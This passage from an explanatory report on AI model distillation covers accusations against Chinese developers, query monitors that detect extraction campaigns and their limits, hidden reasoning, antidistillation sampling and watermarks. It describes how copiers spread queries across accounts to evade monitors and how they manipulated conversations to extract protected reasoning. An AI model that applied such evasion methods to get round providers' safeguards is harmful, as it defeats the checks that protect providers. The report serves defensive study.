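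Large companies may also have less need for the loop, which helps most when queries and prompts are scarce. Alibaba's reported total is about 300,000 times the 500 queries used in several published experiments, and a company with a popular chatbot constantly receives real questions. The loop would be more useful to a small copier with few users, whose campaign might be too small to appear in disclosures like these. Anthropic's latest figures may describe conditions that have since changed, because its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%.

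### Evidence from Chinese research

Providers and the US government made all of the accusations above, but some evidence comes from the people doing the distilling. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for an article that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents describe distillation openly and suggest that it has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

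In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work. In 2025, Alibaba researchers reported that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write non-Chinese examples, then improved and scored the examples before training smaller Qwen models on them. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a smaller model to organise such teams.

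In the projects Reuters describes, the teacher produces answers, translations or plans, and the student only learns from those outputs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is asking an American model a difficult question once and reusing the answer. This is a reason to build and keep a good dataset. A loop in which the student writes the prompts also builds and keeps one, but reusing answers does not require the student to choose the next question.

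### The dispute over how much distillation contributed

The US agencies call distillation the "core" of the accused companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. White House official Michael Kratsios made an earlier and slightly more careful statement, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that such campaigns produce models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

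Lambert's February estimates were closer to the second view. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but did not call distillation a crucial factor in the companies' abilities at that stage.

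The September figures weaken part of this argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days average about 860,000 a day, more than five times the total that Lambert dismissed. But his warning that quantity is a crude measure still applies. Anthropic reports that Zhipu made over three million exchanges in ten days and used most of them to clean outputs it had already collected, so counting each exchange as a new training example would greatly exaggerate the size of its dataset.

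Anthropic states that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It does not give the size of the gains or describe the student models. Even with those details, the research would not show how much the collected answers improved Qwen or Kimi. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, which only the accused companies could do.

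The Chinese government rejects the accusations. The Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry responded to Anthropic's September report by saying it opposed distorting facts to smear China, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

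Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

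The accused companies have said much less. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times when Anthropic accused it in June. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters in November. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told the Global Times that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress. His comments defend the technique but do not address whether Alibaba made the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it. Alibaba itself would have to explain how it chose its prompts.

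## Detecting the loop from the queries a provider receives

A provider can look for extraction by examining who sends the prompts and what the prompts contain. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), companies rely mainly on monitoring requests and on signs from the infrastructure behind them, such as network addresses that several accounts share. When those signs do not connect the accounts, the provider has only the prompts to examine.

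A query monitor searches these prompts for signs of extraction. Its detection rate is the share of extraction traffic that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary traffic that it flags. Some monitors evaluate one account at a time, while others evaluate a batch of prompts from many accounts or a whole week of traffic, so a 1% false-alarm rate can refer to 1% of ordinary accounts, batches or weeks.

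### Distances between images

The first query monitor for neural networks used the distances between a client's images to detect the early image loops. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *PRADA* that distances between ordinary images should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), because distances between random points in a limited space do. Distances between images from Jacobian-based augmentation should not, because each image lies a fixed step away from an earlier one. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel's value by 0.1 produces a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The distance is smaller when some pixels reach the edge of their range, but the loop still produces many distances of similar size.

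For each new image, PRADA takes the class that the teacher assigned, finds the closest stored image of that class from the same client, and records the distance. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards the extreme ones and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)².

Here d₍₁₎, d₍₂₎ and so on are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their mean, and the aᵢ are constants calculated from what a normal sample would look like. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. The monitor raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ.

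With δ set to 0.96, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' loop on a digit classifier after 120 queries, the first 100 of which were seeds. On a traffic-sign classifier, it detected the loop after 430 queries, just as the seeds ran out. It detected an older attack, which began with 5,000 random images, after 5,560 queries on the digit classifier. PRADA was therefore responding to the switch from collected inputs to generated ones, and it detected the loop before the student had learned much beyond the seeds.

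Choosing the threshold was harder for traffic signs. At 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. At 0.94, it caught all four but raised many false alarms in a simulation of a self-driving car, which sends a series of similar pictures as it approaches each sign.

PRADA works best when a program has derived the queries from one another in controlled steps. *D-ADD* (2025) concludes that it is unsuitable against copiers who send unrelated photographs or who train a generator, as DFME does. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a later monitor, SEAT, trains an encoder to measure how similar queries are and flags accounts that send too many similar pairs, on the idea that extraction queries resemble one another in unusual ways. In *HODA* (2021), Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues point out that this approach fails when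 the copier sends natural images that do not resemble one another.

### Why text is harder

The distance between a student model's text prompts is not fixed, because the facts and wording change each time it writes, for example, a question about contract damages. Ordinary users often send prompts that are nearly the same, such as when they rephrase a question after a poor answer or paste the same instructions above every document they want summarised. Similar prompts are therefore weak evidence of extraction.

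*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested the original PRADA and SEAT procedures on text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' prompt streams and 49.0% of extraction streams. SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary accounts and 15.0% of extraction accounts. An alarm from either monitor was therefore almost useless as evidence of extraction, although SEAT's false-alarm rate had been below 0.05% in its original tests on images.

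### Comparing a window of prompts with ordinary traffic

Liu and colleagues propose a monitor that compares whole batches of prompts. The provider collects past prompts that it believes to be ordinary and a window of new prompts, usually 1,500 of them. A sentence encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and the monitor then measures how much the two collections differ, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

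In words, the squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the first collection, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the ordinary prompts have embeddings x₁ to xₘ and the new prompts have embeddings y₁ to yₙ, it is

[1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is

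k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2h²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number h controls how quickly it falls, and the monitor averages the results for four values of h.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 among ordinary prompts, 0.50 among a copier's prompts about contract law, and 0.25 between the two groups. The squared discrepancy is then 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. For two batches of ordinary prompts, it would be close to 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. The discrepancy can be large even if no single prompt looks suspicious.

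The provider sets the threshold without any examples of extraction. It compares 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and takes the value that 95% of the results fall below. This should produce false alarms in about 5% of ordinary windows, but the measured rate was 0.3%, probably because the monitor compares each new window with 20 ordinary batches and averages the results, which reduces random variation. With one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%.

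Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on 14 pairs of extraction and ordinary sources. They also adapted PRADA and SEAT to use the same embeddings and kind of threshold, and both worked much better than the original procedures. The table shows how often each monitor flagged a window, depending on the share of extraction prompts in it.

| Monitor | No extraction (false alarms) | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
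|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy test | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

Another method, which measures how far each prompt lies from the centre of the ordinary ones, caught 70.5% of the windows with 5% extraction but also flagged 14.2% of the ordinary windows.

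Extraction is hard to detect when it makes up a small share of the window. If a fraction ρ of the prompts comes from a copier and the rest are ordinary, the formula gives a squared discrepancy that is on average ρ² times its value for pure extraction. At 5%, the 0.30 in the example shrinks to 0.00075. Larger windows help because they reduce the differences that arise by chance between ordinary batches. On five of the 14 pairs, the detection rate for a 5% share of extraction rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 prompts to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

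QEDKS, the medical loop in which the student's uncertainty determines which question goes to the teacher next, was among the easier extraction sources to detect. This is encouraging, but the result could be due to QEDKS's use of templates or its restriction to medicine. Prompts that a student writes freely might be harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

The ordinary traffic was also more uniform than a real provider's. For QEDKS it was medical questions from real chat logs, but for the other attacks it came from collections such as film reviews, news stories and reading-comprehension questions. The test windows came from the same collections as the reference prompts, so the test did not show how the monitor performs when users' interests change over time. The provider also has to keep extraction prompts out of its reference collection. When they made up 5% of it, the monitor flagged 62.7%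 of ordinary windows.

### Campaigns spread over many accounts

Large campaigns do not have to send many prompts from any one account. Figures Anthropic published in February 2026 work out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, and many ordinary customers send more than that. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied whether a provider could recognise such a campaign if only the prompts connected the accounts.

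The study used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised IP address as an account. Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 belonging to a simulated copier. The copier's accounts together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, and each sent no more than a typical user.

For each week, the monitor embeds every prompt, summarises the subjects each account asks about, and subtracts what was normal over the preceding four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same direction, and scores how concentrated their prompts are. The threshold comes from the scores of the strongest groups in past weeks. Khilar did not shuffle prompts between accounts in those weeks, because that would have erased the coordination among ordinary users and made the threshold too low.

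Khilar designed the monitor on one set of weeks, fixed every choice, and then ran it once on 17 later weeks. The simplest version of the campaign drew its queries from MetaMathQA, a public dataset of generated mathematics problems. The three main detectors caught it in 86%, 97% and 100% of the weeks, with false-alarm rates of just under 2%, about twice the intended 1%. On the development weeks, monitors that judged each account separately had caught the same campaign at most 1% of the time.

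Even a quick alarm comes after the student has learned something. Khilar trained a student with 360 million parameters on the same kind of mathematics problems, using answers from the dataset instead of a live teacher. The first alarm usually came in the first week, by which time the student's score on GSM8K would have risen by 8.8 points. With 10,000 answers, it rose by 15.9 points. A different student, with half a billion parameters, gained 9.8 points from 100 answers and nothing more from 900. It probably needed to learn only the answer format. A loop of 100 answers could finish long before a weekly monitor had enough prompts to analyze.

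### The benign-coordination barrier

Ordinary users also act in groups without meaning to. Hundreds of students ask about the same homework in the week it is due, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group will find one every week, even if no one is copying the model. A campaign is therefore visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users, a limit Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier.

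If ψ(G) is the monitor's score for a group G, and α is the false-alarm rate that the provider will accept, the barrier B is the smallest value for which

P( highest ψ(G) among ordinary groups in a week ≤ B ) ≥ 1 − α.

The monitor detects a campaign exactly when the campaign's score exceeds the barrier B. Suppose that in 99 of the past 100 weeks, the highest score of any ordinary group was below 3.1. With α at 1%, B is then about 3.1, so a campaign that scores 2.8 goes unnoticed, even if hardly any other group scores above 1 in an average week.

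Khilar acknowledges that this is close to restating what a threshold is. The definition is still useful because it depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure the barrier without having seen a campaign. Coordination can also change a good deal over time. Khilar compared how strongly accounts moved together with how strongly they did so when the same prompts were shuffled between accounts, and the ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones.

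A simple argument shows what happens when a campaign looks exactly like some ordinary group. Say that such a group appears in a share π of ordinary weeks. The monitor cannot tell the two apart, so it must flag the ordinary group as often as it would flag the campaign. These mistakes alone produce a false-alarm rate of π times the detection rate, and the total may not exceed α. The detection rate is therefore at most

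α/π.

If the ordinary group appears in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Better statistics would not raise this limit, so the provider would need a different kind of information that separates the two groups.

### Subject matter, not authorship

The table gives the share of development weeks in which Khilar's main detector and Liu and colleagues' discrepancy test caught a campaign of 50 accounts, for each kind of prompt the accounts sent.

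| Prompts | Khilar's main detector | Discrepancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems (MetaMathQA) | 93% | 60% |
| Generated programming tasks (Magicoder) | 62% | 32% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects (Alpaca) | 1% | 1% |
| Real users' prompts on one narrow subject | 12% | 27% |
| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 1% | 1% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.7% | 11.6% |

The main detector caught the mathematics campaign in 93% of weeks in this run, and in 79% to 88% of weeks in three other runs. It caught the Alpaca campaign in only 1% of weeks, no more often than it caught random prompts from real people. An OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca instructions, so model-written prompts alone did not make the campaign detectable.

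The last row also shows a much higher false-alarm rate than the discrepancy test's 0.3%. Khilar set the thresholds to allow false alarms in 1% of weeks, but on real traffic they occurred in 11.6%. The studies used different thresholds and units, but changing traffic probably explains much of the gap.

The detector recognises a group of accounts that concentrate on a subject most people rarely ask about. Khilar had expected it to recognise generated data, but further tests ruled this out. Human-written GSM8K questions set it off in 94% of weeks, compared with 79% for the generated problems in the comparable run.

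The detector can therefore also flag ordinary customers. When a few accounts ran through the GSM8K test questions, as a company might do to benchmark a model, they set off the detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as the extraction campaign did. A company that did this one week in five would by itself cause false alarms in about 16% of all weeks. Benchmarking on MMLU, which covers many subjects, set off the detector in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

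These results suggest that the loop's visibility depends mostly on its subject and on how its prompts spread. A loop that asks only about contract law resembles the mathematics campaign. If its prompts narrow from round to round, as they often do, it should become easier to detect, although neither study tested this. A loop that tries to copy a general assistant is closer to Alpaca. But *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* points out that copying general ability usually takes many more queries, which gives the provider other signals, such as volume.

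A monitor might instead look for signs that a model wrote the prompts. Khilar trained a classifier to separate real users' mathematics questions from ones that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had rewritten. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time, but Khilar did not test it as a detector. Its usefulness would depend on how many legitimate customers use software to write their prompts, and that number is probably large now that AI agents are widely used.

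In Khilar's tests, detection fell sharply, sometimes to zero, when an extraction campaign adapted to the monitor. Prompts from real users may be impossible to detect from their content.

### Signs of the loop itself

None of the monitors for text tests specifically for a loop. The discrepancy test gives the same result if the prompts within a window are shuffled, and Khilar's monitor ignores the order of prompts within a week. Yet a loop should differ most from a fixed list in the order and timing of its prompts. Most claims about these signs are inferences, because the published tests cover only parts of the question.

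The most distinctive sign would be later prompts that depend on earlier answers. Suppose the teacher mentions frustration in an answer to one account, and the next day three other accounts ask about it. The provider cannot be sure the questions are connected to the answer, since the subject may have been in the news. Khilar simulated a way around this problem, in which the provider randomly chose one of four equivalent suggestions for a follow-up question to include in each answer. Because the provider made the choice, a match between the suggestions shown to some accounts and the later questions of others would be hard to explain by shared interests.

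When the simulated copier used 10% of the suggestions, the provider detected the campaign within four weeks in 62% of runs. It never detected a campaign that used a fixed list of prompts, so the method was responding to dependence between accounts. But the method flagged an ordinary team whose members shared their answers exactly as often as it flagged the copier. Such dependence shows that people or programs are working together, but the provider still has to find out why.

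Later queries probably show the influence of earlier answers more clearly in some loops than in others. QEDKS and MapSteal take their next subjects directly from the teacher's answers, so a provider could look for terms from its answers in later queries. When the student writes the prompts, earlier answers affect them only through training. The provider might then see questions about a subject, such as damages, stop once the student has learned it, with no shared phrase connecting one round to the next.

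The closest research on dependent queries is *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which studies how to find, among ordinary queries, sequences that an attacker adapts to a classifier's earlier outputs. That attacker is looking for an adversarial example close to one original input, whereas the prompts in an extraction loop have no such common starting point.

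A second possible sign is that the prompts get harder over time, because a copier who keeps choosing prompts the student finds hard should need harder ones as the student improves. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used difficulty to detect extraction, but only of image classifiers. They saved copies of the teacher at intervals during its training. They counted an image as easy if the early copies already gave it the same class as the finished teacher, and as hard if only the later copies did. Ordinary images included many easy ones and extraction images very few, so 100 images from a client were enough to detect most of the attacks they tested.

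That method compares the overall mix of easy and hard images but does not check whether the mix changes from round to round. A provider could in principle add such a check for text, for example by having a small model attempt each prompt and recording how often it fails. But people also ask harder questions as they learn, so someone taking a course in contract law might show the same trend as a student model.

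For a more specific test, a provider could train a stand-in for the student and use it to predict the next prompts. *FDINet* (2023) compares several monitors for image classifiers, including Extraction Monitor, which trains such a stand-in on the queries that clients send. If most prompts in a new batch are ones that a stand-in trained on the earlier answers still handles poorly, that would be fairly direct evidence of a loop. None of these studies includes this test, and training a stand-in for every suspicious group of accounts could be expensive.

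The third sign would be bursts of prompts separated by pauses for retraining. A copier who retrains after every 120 answers might send 120 prompts in a few minutes, stop for some hours, and then send 120 more. Not every loop would show this pattern; QEDKS, for example, retrains after every answer and would send a prompt roughly every 14 seconds. Legitimate customers could also produce bursts, since many companies run automatic jobs at fixed times. Khilar lists timing among the features the study did not test, and Liu and colleagues' monitor uses only the text of the prompts.

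Combining these signs may work better than relying on any one of them. Khilar's detector mainly confuses benchmarking with extraction, but a benchmark is normally a fixed list of questions, so evidence that later prompts depend on earlier answers would help to separate the two. Prompts from a team that shares answers would also show this dependence, but the team would have no reason to ask about exactly the subjects where a newly trained model is weak.

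A useful experiment would run a real loop with a live teacher, mix the loop's prompts into recorded traffic, and test how often a monitor catches them in their original order and in random order. If the monitor caught the original order more often, it would be detecting the loop and not just the prompts' subject matter.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means at scale

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when extraction is rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 active accounts, 50 of which belong to a copier. A monitor that checks each account once a week, catches all 50, and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 1,000 ordinary accounts, so fewer than one in 20 alarms would be correct.

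In general, if p is the share of accounts that belong to a copier, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

The table applies this to the same 100,000 accounts, still assuming that the monitor catches all 50.

| False-alarm rate | Ordinary accounts flagged per week | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 5% |
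| 0.3% | 300 | 14% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 83% |

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate must be as low as the share of accounts that are copiers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a provider that suspended every flagged account would cut off about 1,000 legitimate customers a week to stop 50 copiers.

Requiring an alarm in two separate weeks would lower the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% only if the weeks were independent, and they usually are not. A company that benchmarks a model every Monday will trigger the monitor every week for the same reason, so requiring a second alarm filters out chance errors but not this kind.

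Khilar's monitor instead judges the whole week's traffic at once, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about one false alarm every two years. After an alarm, the provider still has to decide which accounts to investigate. Khilar tested small populations in which the copier held between 14% and 50% of all accounts. The group picked out by the main detector consisted almost entirely of the copier's accounts but included only 12% to 31% of them. At shares of 2.5% or less, still up to 50 times the share in the example, Khilar found no detector that both kept false alarms low and caught the campaign reliably. One of the detectors would flag an estimated 160 ordinary accounts a week in a population of 100,000.

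Khilar therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason for human review and combining it with other evidence linking the accounts. If payment records or network addresses have already exposed some of them, a provider can use the prompts to help find the rest. In simulations with up to 10,000 accounts, Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added those whose prompts differed from normal in the ways most similar to theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts, but the calculation used the campaign's true size and thresholds that a provider could not have set in advance.

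## Changing the teacher's answers and finding traces in the student

A provider that suspects extraction can block the request or close the account. It can also keep answering but give the student less to learn from. If the copying succeeds anyway, the student may contain traces of the teacher's answers, which the provider can test for.

### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary instead. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports results from Anthropic's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI also found students learned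 more from exact reasoning than from summaries in coding and defensive security work.

Withholding the reasoning is complicated because the model needs it again later in the conversation. Anthropic's API gives it to the customer in encrypted blocks, which the customer returns with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that copiers had been editing the text before a block to make Claude reveal its contents. The API now returns an error if anything before the block has changed, unless the customer chooses to have Claude continue without the block. The rule covers accounts opened since 31 August 2026 and, on the newest models, all accounts.

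OpenAI has had the same problem. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who obtained protected reasoning by manipulating conversations, without breaking encryption. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

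Those percentages measure how often the reasoning leaks, which may matter less than it seems. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of defences stop too early, because a serious copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, students trained with the help of summaries and final answers performed about as well after reinforcement learning as students trained on full reasoning. These students had at most three billion parameters and worked on mathematics. OpenAI's comparison also included light reinforcement learning, and exact reasoning still gave better results, so its advantage may depend on the task and on how much further training follows.

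Hiding the teacher's reasoning probably has little effect on which prompts a loop chooses. QEDKS and MapSteal find their next topics in the visible answer, and a student can write its own prompts without the teacher's reasoning. The contract-law student would still get an explanation of damages, because a customer who asks for one needs it too. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where leaving out steps would harm an honest researcher as much as a copier.

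### Anthropic's results from October 2026

The reduction of around 90 to 99% that Anthropic announced in October is in the extraction of Claude's reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) explains that Anthropic estimated how many reasoning tokens copiers were extracting from its platform before and after its new measures. The measures include the restrictions on encrypted blocks and a two-stage classifier that screens for requests to reveal protected reasoning. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began.

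Such an estimate can only count extraction that the company recognises. Suppose copiers took 1,000 units of reasoning before the change, and Anthropic knew about 800. If the known part fell by 99% and the rest stayed the same, the total would fall by about 79%. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the measures together, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

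Even a real 99% reduction could leave enough for a small loop. If Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges fell by that much, 1.5 million would remain, about 3,000 times the budget in several of the published experiments. A large company trying to copy general reasoning would lose far more than a copier who needs 500 answers about contract law.

The defenses also affect legitimate developers. Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-alarm rate below 0.1%, so a company that sends 10,000 requests a day could lose up to ten of them. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds, including ones it blocks by mistake. Programs that shorten old messages, insert reminders or change the available tools during a conversation may need rewriting to avoid errors. Developers can also avoid these errors by dropping the encrypted blocks, but Claude may then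 use many more tokens. Anthropic has also given up revenue, since the copiers were paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of their traffic.

O’Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all. Customers pay for those tokens, and the reasoning is often where they can first see that an automated agent is going wrong. A summary may omit the step that would have shown them the problem.

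### Antidistillation sampling

A provider could instead show its reasoning but make the text bad for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher picks each token, aiming for text that still has high probability under the teacher but makes a student trained on it worse at a chosen task.

The provider doesn't know what student the copier has, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, which the researchers call a proxy. Let ℓ be the proxy's loss on the task that the provider wants to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems. For each possible next token v, Δ(v) measures how much ℓ would rise if the proxy took one small training step on that token. The teacher then picks v with a probability proportional to

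exp( log T(v)/τ + λ·Δ(v) ),

where T(v) is the teacher's normal probability for the token, τ controls how random its choices are, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that τ is 1 and the teacher is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If λ·Δ is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the probabilities become 0.40 and 0.60, and the token that harms the student becomes the more likely choice.

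Calculating Δ directly would require a separate training step and test for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient of ℓ once and making a second copy of the proxy, shifted a tiny distance ε in the direction that makes it worse at the task. Then

Δ(v) ≈ [ log P′(v) − log P(v) ] / ε,

where P is the original proxy's probability for the token and P′ the worse copy's. If the worse copy finds a token more likely, training on that token pulls a model towards the worse copy. The provider only has to run both copies once for each token it generates.

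The researchers tested the defence on a seven-billion-parameter teacher, using a proxy and a student from different model families with three billion parameters each. They strengthened the defence until distillation made the student less accurate. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems at that strength. When they got the same effect by making the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy fell to 20%.

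However, accuracy can make the defended text seem better than it is. In one sample from a setting where the teacher was about 71% accurate, the reasoning began with a string of unrelated words and an apology for being able to handle only a certain kind of software request, followed by a correct solution. Another sample, from a setting where the teacher was 82% accurate, was mostly readable, with a few odd phrases. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should measure fluency and usability as well as accuracy, which seems right if customers are expected to pay for the text.

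Later methods try to do less visible damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has finished it. Rewriting reduced the student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to about 10%, close to what guessing would achieve. Swapping individual tokens was much less effective, perhaps because the researchers changed only 30 of them.

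Reinforcement learning also weakens this defence. Javaheri and colleagues ran antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After distillation alone, the students were clearly worse than one trained on normal answers. After reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings did almost as well as that student, and better than one that had not gone through distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but it also made the teacher perform so badly that it was hardly worth copying. The researchers think that even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

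### What a spoiled answer does to later prompts

Savani et al. and Javaheri et al. trained each student on a single collection of answers, so neither tested antidistillation sampling on a loop. Researchers have tested altered answers against loops that copy image classifiers. *MisGUIDE*, for example, tests a defence against DFME and DisGUIDE. But a class label, unlike a text answer, contains no topics for the student to ask about next, so those tests leave out one of the main ways an altered text answer could affect later prompts.

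False statements would probably spread only a little. In the earlier illustration, half the prompts build on a previous answer and the teacher accepts 60% of false premises. If the provider deliberately makes 20% of its answers wrong, the share of wrong answers settles at 25%, and most of those still come from the provider's own changes.

The effect on prompt selection could be larger. If the teacher gives inconsistent answers about damages, the student's uncertainty on the subject stays high, and a rule that selects prompts by uncertainty could waste queries on it, as it can on badly posed questions. Consistent falsehoods are easier to learn, so the student's uncertainty might fall and the rule would select prompts on other subjects. The student would then be worse, and the cause would be less obvious to the copier.

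Shorter or vaguer answers might make a loop that takes its topics from the teacher run out of topics, but only if the answers became much worse. MapSteal needs just one new topic per call to keep its waiting list from shrinking. In medicine it accepted about 2.6 per call, so the provider would have to suppress more than 60% of them.

Antidistillation sampling might also lose some of its effect over several rounds. Its penalty is based on how one small training step affects a fixed proxy on a fixed task, but the student in a loop changes every round. A penalty calculated on mathematics problems may hardly affect a student that is learning contract law. However, most loops keep their old training pairs, so an altered answer harms the student again in every later round unless a filter removes it.

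### Altering answers without telling the user

Under Anthropic's restrictions on encrypted blocks, the developer gets an error or a list of the blocks that the interface dropped. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI instead ask American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that copiers gain less from their campaigns. A subtle change is harder to work around than a visible block, which lets the copier see which requests to change. But the agencies also report that these campaigns already use quality checks to look for countermeasures. The alteration therefore has to be small enough to pass the checks and large enough to survive later training, and Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that this range may be narrow.

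Hidden changes also make false alarms more harmful, because customers whom a monitor wrongly flagged would get worse answers and not know to complain. For example, a lawyer given a slightly wrong deadline for bringing a claim may rely on it and miss the real one, whereas after an error message they could look up the answer elsewhere. Altering only the reasoning and leaving the final answer correct would reduce this harm, but it would still hurt people who use the reasoning to check the answer.

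With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic introduced related safeguards against people using the model to develop competing ones. These could make Claude less effective without the user being told, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, objected, and believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Anthropic said in the same announcement that its measures against distillation would be visible to users.

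### Watermarks that survive training

Some changes to an answer are meant to be harmless to the reader and useful as evidence later. In one common kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into two lists at every step, and the teacher slightly favours the "green" one. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of n tokens contains g green ones, the test statistic is

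z = (g − γn) / √( nγ(1 − γ) ).

Without a watermark, z is usually between −2 and 2.

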